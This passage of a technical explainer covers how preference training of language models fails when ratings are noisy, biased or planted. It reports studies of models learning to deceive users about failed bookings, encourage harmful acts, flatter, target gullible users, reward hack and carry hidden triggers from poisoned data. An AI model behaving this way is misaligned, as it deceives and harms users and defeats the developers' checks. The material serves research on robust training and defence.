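Rafailov's team attributes the problem to the loss depending only on the gap between the two responses in a pair, which does not constrain their total probability. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. A policy that splits its probability equally between those two minimises the loss, but a policy that puts nearly all of its probability on the third, which nobody rated, can minimise it too. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair,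 all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

In conditional training, moving probability to an unrated response increases the loss, which falls only when the samples in the dataset become more likely after their own rating tokens. This supports the claim that conditioning stays closer to its data than DPO does, although that data includes the raters' errors. A direct test would train a conditional model, a DPO model and a reinforcement learning model on the same flawed ratings, and compare their true quality at equal average ratings. If the average ratings weren't matched, conditioning could look safer only because it had raised them less.

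Later work tries to repair the preference methods instead of replacing them. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reweights samples to correct for the difference between the policy that wrote them and the one being trained. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) brings back a learned scorer. Its method, DP3O, trains a model to estimate how probable each preference is, then trains the policy on those probabilities instead of the raters' yes-or-no choices. This should limit how far a single comparison can push the policy. With a yes-or-no choice, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two implicit rewards grows, so only the rest of the training set-up stops the gap from growing. If the estimated preference is 90%, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.9/0.1),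 or about 2.2, and rises beyond that.

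## When the ratings are wrong

Ratings can be wrong at random, for example when a tired rater clicks the wrong button. They can also be wrong in a consistent direction, for example when raters approve of flattering answers they can't check. People can also plant false ratings to change what a model learns. Random errors are the easiest to correct, but the standard corrections don't work on consistent or planted errors and can make them slightly worse.

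### Random errors

Suppose a faulty form reverses 20% of each response's marks in the toy dataset. A loses 50 of its 250 good marks and gains 50 from its bad ones, so it still has 250. B falls from 180 good marks to 148, C falls from 90 to 74, and D rises from 20 to 52. The table shows what an ideal model would then write after the good token.

| Response | Reference model | Correct marks | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
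|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, correct | 50% | 46% | 48% | 49% |
| B: correct, explained | 20% | 33% | 28% | 23% |
| C: flattering, wrong | 10% | 17% | 14% | 11% |
| D: refusal | 20% | 4% | 10% | 17% |

Reversing a fraction ε of the marks turns an approval rate p into ε + (1 − 2ε)·p. This still rises with p as long as ε is below one half, so B and C remain the best-rated responses and D the worst. But the differences between approval rates are multiplied by 1 − 2ε, which weakens the steering. With correct marks, the good token raises the chance of approval by a careful rater from 54% to 69%. With 20% of marks reversed, the good token raises that chance only to 63%, and with 40% reversed, to 57%.

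Collecting more marks with the same error rate doesn't change these percentages. But a developer who knows ε can recover the original counts by giving each good mark a weight of (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and each bad mark a weight of −ε/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.2, the weights are 4/3 and −1/3, and B's 148 good and 52 bad marks give 180 again.

### A loss that allows for reversed preferences

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) apply the same correction to comparisons. They assume that every preference has the same probability ε of being reversed. Let ℓ(w,l) be the DPO loss when the dataset records w as preferred to l. They seek a corrected loss L whose average over possible reversals equals the DPO loss on the true preference.

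If the rater really prefers w, the dataset records that preference with probability 1 − ε and the opposite with probability ε. The same reasoning applies if the rater really prefers l, which gives two equations:

(1 − ε)·L(w,l) + ε·L(l,w) = ℓ(w,l)

(1 − ε)·L(l,w) + ε·L(w,l) = ℓ(l,w)

Multiplying the first by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, removes L(l,w). The factor left in front of L(w,l) is (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε, so

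L(w,l) = [(1 − ε)·ℓ(w,l) − ε·ℓ(l,w)] / (1 − 2ε)

Robust DPO (rDPO) uses this loss. With ε = 0 it is ordinary DPO, and at ε = 0.5 the labels are pure noise and the denominator is zero. An older heuristic, conservative DPO, adds the two terms instead of subtracting them and has no denominator. It keeps the model from becoming too confident in any single label, but its average differs from the DPO loss on correct labels.

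The correction requires more data. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound that grows with 1/(1 − 2ε), so reaching the same accuracy takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons. That is 2.8 times as many at an error rate ε of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

rDPO also pushes harder on every pair, including those with wrong labels. It adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to DPO's weight on a pair, so at ε = 0.2 the weight never falls below one third, however well the policy already ranks the pair. The proofs assume limits on the size of the policy's parameters. Without such limits, long training could make over-optimisation worse.

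*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) takes an approach that doesn't require knowing ε. It uses losses for which the value on a label and the value on its reverse add up to a constant c. The average loss under noise is then

(1 − ε)·ℓ + ε·(c − ℓ) = ε·c + (1 − 2ε)·ℓ

This loss has its minimum in the same place as the loss on correct labels for any ε below one half. KTO's loss also has this property when good and bad samples have equal weight. However, such a loss is nearly flat for pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong, so the policy learns little from them.

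### How much noise hurts trained models

Ray Chowdhury's team tested the correction by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences for 10,000 training pairs, and the team reversed 40% of them at random. The table gives the classifier's average score for the trained models' reviews, with a maximum of 1.

| Training labels and loss | DPO | Reward model, then PPO |
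|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% reversed, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% reversed, conservative loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% reversed, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Using a separate reward model did not protect against the noise, and with the ordinary loss it did worse than DPO. The test suited the correction because the errors were random and the team had removed pairs with nearly equal scores. rDPO's advantage was smaller on Anthropic's dialogue data, with ε set to 0.1. It improved the win rate of Llama 2 7B by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

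Later work also finds that noise makes models worse, but not every measure shows it. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), the win rates of two DPO variants declined as label noise increased, but one of them became slightly better at ranking test pairs. The paper suggests that noise kept this variant from overfitting to weak preferences. A developer who checked only ranking accuracy would have missed the decline in the quality of the model's responses.

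The error rate is also hard to know. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that an ε between 0.05 and 0.2 covers most real annotation noise. At 0.2, the good token in the toy case keeps about 60% of its benefit. Disagreement between raters is a poor guide to ε, because two careful raters may have different tastes. When *On Symmetric Losses* compared methods on Llama 3.2 3B with up to 40% of labels reversed, it gave rDPO the true error rate, which a developer wouldn't have.

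Other methods look for individual wrong labels instead of assuming the same error rate for every label. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lists several. ROPO reduces the influence of samples with uncertain labels and filters out suspicious ones. PerpCorrect compares how well a language model predicts the two responses in a pair, and corrects labels that don't fit the comparison. The 2026 paper's own method learns a weight for each sample. All of these methods depend on wrong labels looking different from correct ones.

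### Errors that raters share

The 90 good marks for flattering wrong answers don't look unusual. Raters consistently approve of such answers, so a model that fits the other ratings well will fit these too. With 540 good marks in total, the estimate that 17% go to flattering wrong answers has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Collecting 100 times as many marks would reduce the standard error to 0.16 points, but it wouldn't correct the raters' mistake.

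Correcting for random noise makes the result slightly worse. If a careful rater would reject every C, 90 of the 1,000 marks are wrong, an error rate of 9%. Applying the correction with ε = 0.09 would raise C's share after the good token from 17% to 18%. All the mistakes are good marks given to C, so the error rate for C is 90%, far above the limit of one half. The correction instead assumes that a few of C's good marks and a few of its bad marks are wrong.

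*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) names cognitive errors and social biases as causes of noise, but represents them with a single noise rate below one half. One rate can't describe a bias that affects only flattering answers. To correct such a bias, a developer needs information from a source that doesn't share it, such as a checker with access to the right answer.

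### Training on users' approval

Users of a chat assistant have stronger reasons than paid raters to reward the wrong thing, because they may want agreement and often can't see what the assistant did. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, and another language model gave the marks those users might give. The researchers then used KTO to train the model on the rated conversations, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

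The conversations covered four situations, and the model learned a different way to win approval in each:

- Users who wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drug use, approved of being encouraged. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
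- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and rated the rest of the conversation more highly if they did. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- Users revealed their political views in their questions. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

The model had been through safety training and behaved well at first, except in some cases in the third situation. The harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. The team saw similar results in early experiments with a variant of expert iteration, which repeatedly trains a model on its best-rated outputs, so the problem isn't specific to KTO. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

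In these experiments, every user gave feedback that the model could game. Williams and colleagues then made only a small share of users gameable in the conversations where users wanted encouragement. The gameable users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users appeared independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to treat the two groups differently when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as some other trait distinguished them.

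The small share of gameable users offers little protection because the formula for the KL-regularised optimum applies to each prompt separately, and here the prompt includes the user's traits. Suppose harmful encouragement gets a thumbs up from 90% of gameable users and 10% of others. If 2% of users are gameable, its average approval is only 11.6%, so a model that couldn't tell users apart would learn to avoid it. But for a gameable user's prompt, only the 90% matters. Rarity would help only if the training data contained too few gameable users for the model to learn the pattern, and 2% was enough.

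Two remedies had limited success. The team first mixed public safety data into every round, but harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when this data made up as much as 75% of the training data. Then, before training, they had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful. They tried four versions of this filter, including one with a written set of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

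Filtering failed in two ways. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, and the judge didn't reliably detect this. In the conversations about harmful desires and politics, the judge removed most of the clearly bad samples, but the model still learned to misbehave from the borderline ones that remained.

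Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores but didn't remove the harmful behaviour. These tests rarely include users who trigger that behaviour, so a developer has to inspect conversations like those in the training data.

The experiments didn't involve real users, and Williams and colleagues say the conversations about trying something harmful are unrealistic. They argue that this matters less because a small minority of users whose feedback can be gamed is enough to cause the problem. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made models better at misleading human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

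### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Thumbs-up data helped make GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic in a ChatGPT update that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

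OpenAI trains these updates with reinforcement learning on several reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable responses, so it probably made the sycophancy worse.

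The thumbs-up data may not have caused the failure on its own. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't publish a comparison with a version of the update that lacked the thumbs-up data.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because some of them relied on the same kind of feedback. Before release, the company tried the update on a small number of users, a kind of trial it generally judges by measures like thumbs-up rates and usage patterns. These users seemed to like the model. The company's other behaviour tests also looked good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

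In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says the update focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That could help with advice that users later regret, but not with errors they never discover. In the later post, OpenAI also promises to test for sycophancy before each release, and says it may block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the metrics look good.

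### When bad behaviour earns good ratings

A program that rates code can make consistent errors too. If it runs only a few known tests, a solution that stores the expected outputs gets the same rating as one that solves the problem. Researchers call exploiting such an error reward hacking. Training on samples that do this teaches the model to reward hack, and the effects can spread well beyond code.

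*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines a reward-hacking version of OpenAI's o3-mini and a GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of hacks, and compares each with a model that had not learned to hack. It tests the models for deception in particular, and reports what it calls suggestive evidence that reward hacking led to some other misaligned behaviour.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found broader effects when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on reward hacks and, separately, on code with hidden security flaws. In both cases, the model began to give misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. Fine-tuning on similar samples without the bad behaviour didn't have this effect. A third dataset contained only odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. A rater looking for harmful content would probably have approved all of it, but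 fine-tuning on it also made the model broadly misaligned.

In a real dataset, bad samples are usually mixed with many good ones. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that this mixing can hide the damage without removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4.1 with only 20% insecure code. Some misalignment remained with 5% insecure code.

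The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the training data were recipes, and all the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient. When fish recipes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions. It sometimes gave misaligned answers when the questions mentioned the sea or fishing, for example in 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip. In models trained on insecure code, further training on 10,000 helpful conversations weakened the effect, but GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the Python cue was present.

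These datasets contained no ratings, but a developer who filters by rating will end up with the same sort of mixture if the raters miss one kind of bad sample.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts instead of the ratings. If a dataset contains reward hacks, the developer adds an instruction such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" to every training prompt, then fine-tunes as usual. The developer leaves the instruction out when the model is deployed. The aim is for the model to learn to hack only when asked to, while still learning the useful parts of the samples.

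Tan's team developed the method at the same time as Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan and colleagues explain it in terms of surprise. Fine-tuning changes a model most when the samples are improbable under its current predictions. A prompt that already asks for the unwanted behaviour makes the samples less surprising, so training is less likely to make that behaviour general.

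In one example, the training data were mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. The instruction has to describe the behaviour. When the training data were insecure code, "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment, and so did a longer prompt saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error. A prompt worded much like the longer one that didn't mention errors had no such effect. Models trained with the "malicious, evil" prompt still learned to write insecure code, perhaps because the prompt targeted malice rather than the code.

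To test whether models could still learn useful skills from flawed data, Wichers and colleagues trained the Qwen 2 7B base model on programming solutions that were all reward hacks. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the trained model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training, probably because it had learned to follow instructions and write proper code. All four prompts worked better than training normally and asking for a general solution only when using the model.

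Another of their experiments closely matches the toy assistant whose users always guess right. The training data were arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always correct, and the response praised the user before solving the problem. A two-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on this data learned to agree with users who were wrong. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the task. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

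One suggested rule is to choose the prompt that draws out the most bad behaviour before training. Across four settings, the correlation between how much bad behaviour a prompt drew out and its later success ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The rule failed for the Qwen 2 base model, which ignored the instructions before training.

### Inoculation against labelling by rating

Conditional training also ties bad behaviour to something in the prompt, but it needs a rating for every sample. If raters mistakenly mark flattering answers as good, those answers end up after the good token. Inoculation needs only a description of the fault, so in the toy case the developer could put "Agree with the user, even if the guess is wrong" in front of all 540 samples rated good without knowing which 90 are flattering.

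The instruction would be false for most of those samples, which might teach the model to ignore it. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation also worked when only half the programming samples were hacks, and that adding the instructions to entirely clean data didn't significantly harm the skills being taught. Inoculation did make one model trained on Reddit posts worse at following general instructions. Their experiments didn't include a dataset with as few faults as the toy case.

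However, an inoculation prompt covers only the faults its author thought of, while ratings can record problems that nobody predicted, if raters notice them. The two methods could be combined, with ratings for the faults that raters can see and an inoculation prompt for a known weakness in the raters.

Inoculation also relies more on generalisation than conditional training does. Conditional training includes samples after both the good and the bad token. If every training prompt contains the inoculation instruction, training includes no examples without it. Good behaviour in ordinary use then depends on how well the network distinguishes prompts with the instruction from prompts without it.

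That separation is often incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues found that models inoculated with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also misbehaved under harmless instructions, such as a request to be maximally truth-seeking. In another experiment, the dataset contained answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. When asked their name in the format used in the data, models trained without inoculation said they were Hitler in 31% of answers, while most inoculated models almost never did. But restoring the inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", raised the rate to nearly 100%. Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in many answers.

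Using a special token instead of ordinary words doesn't solve this. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) ties unwanted behaviour to a newly learned token, and reports that related cues still brought the behaviour back, and that negating the instruction or replacing the token with an English synonym often did too. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts bring back more of the behaviour when they produce internal activations closer to those of the inoculation prompt.

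Training a model on its own answers helps in some cases. Dubiński's team had GPT-4.1 write false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on those answers with the same prompt. When given that prompt later, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions about 12% of the time, compared with 22% after training on another model's answers. It gave none under prompts with a different meaning. The same approach helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a further step of training the inoculated model to give its normal answers even when the inoculation prompt is present.

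Inoculation can also make a model easier to misuse. It made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to follow instructions to misbehave. Longer training sometimes made inoculation less effective.

### Planted ratings

Anyone who can submit ratings can try to influence the model. An attacker doesn't need to change many ratings, for the same reason that it was enough for 2% of users to be gameable. If the planted ratings cover only one narrow kind of prompt, they can be 1% of the dataset and still be all the ratings for that kind. A correction for random errors would assume a 1% error rate for every kind of prompt, so it would barely correct the planted ratings.

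*PoisonBench* (2024) tests attacks that alter a small portion of preference pairs, for example to make a model mention a particular brand or politician. The effects can spread to triggers that don't appear in the altered data, which makes them harder to find. A hidden trigger may require few samples. In the dataset based on Hitler's biography, only 90 of roughly 3,090 answers (about 3%) carried the persona, and the finished model adopted it when a prompt used the format of those answers. The answers were planted rather than the ratings, but falsely high ratings could get such answers past a filter.

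*Best-of-Venom* (2024) reports that trying to find the planted samples doesn't work well as a defence for preference data, because the planted pairs are hard to tell from real ones. Tan's team had more success with inoculation. They trained a model on equal numbers of secure and insecure programs, with a secret trigger in the prompts for the insecure ones. An instruction that described bad behaviour in response to "an unusual token" largely disabled the trigger, although it didn't name the token or identify the affected samples. Instructions that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective, so the developer has to suspect this kind of attack.

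*Best-of-Venom* finds that planting rated samples has less effect if the reward model and the language model learn from separate data. A developer who trains the language model directly on the ratings can't separate the data like this, because the same planted samples supply both the text to imitate and its high rating.
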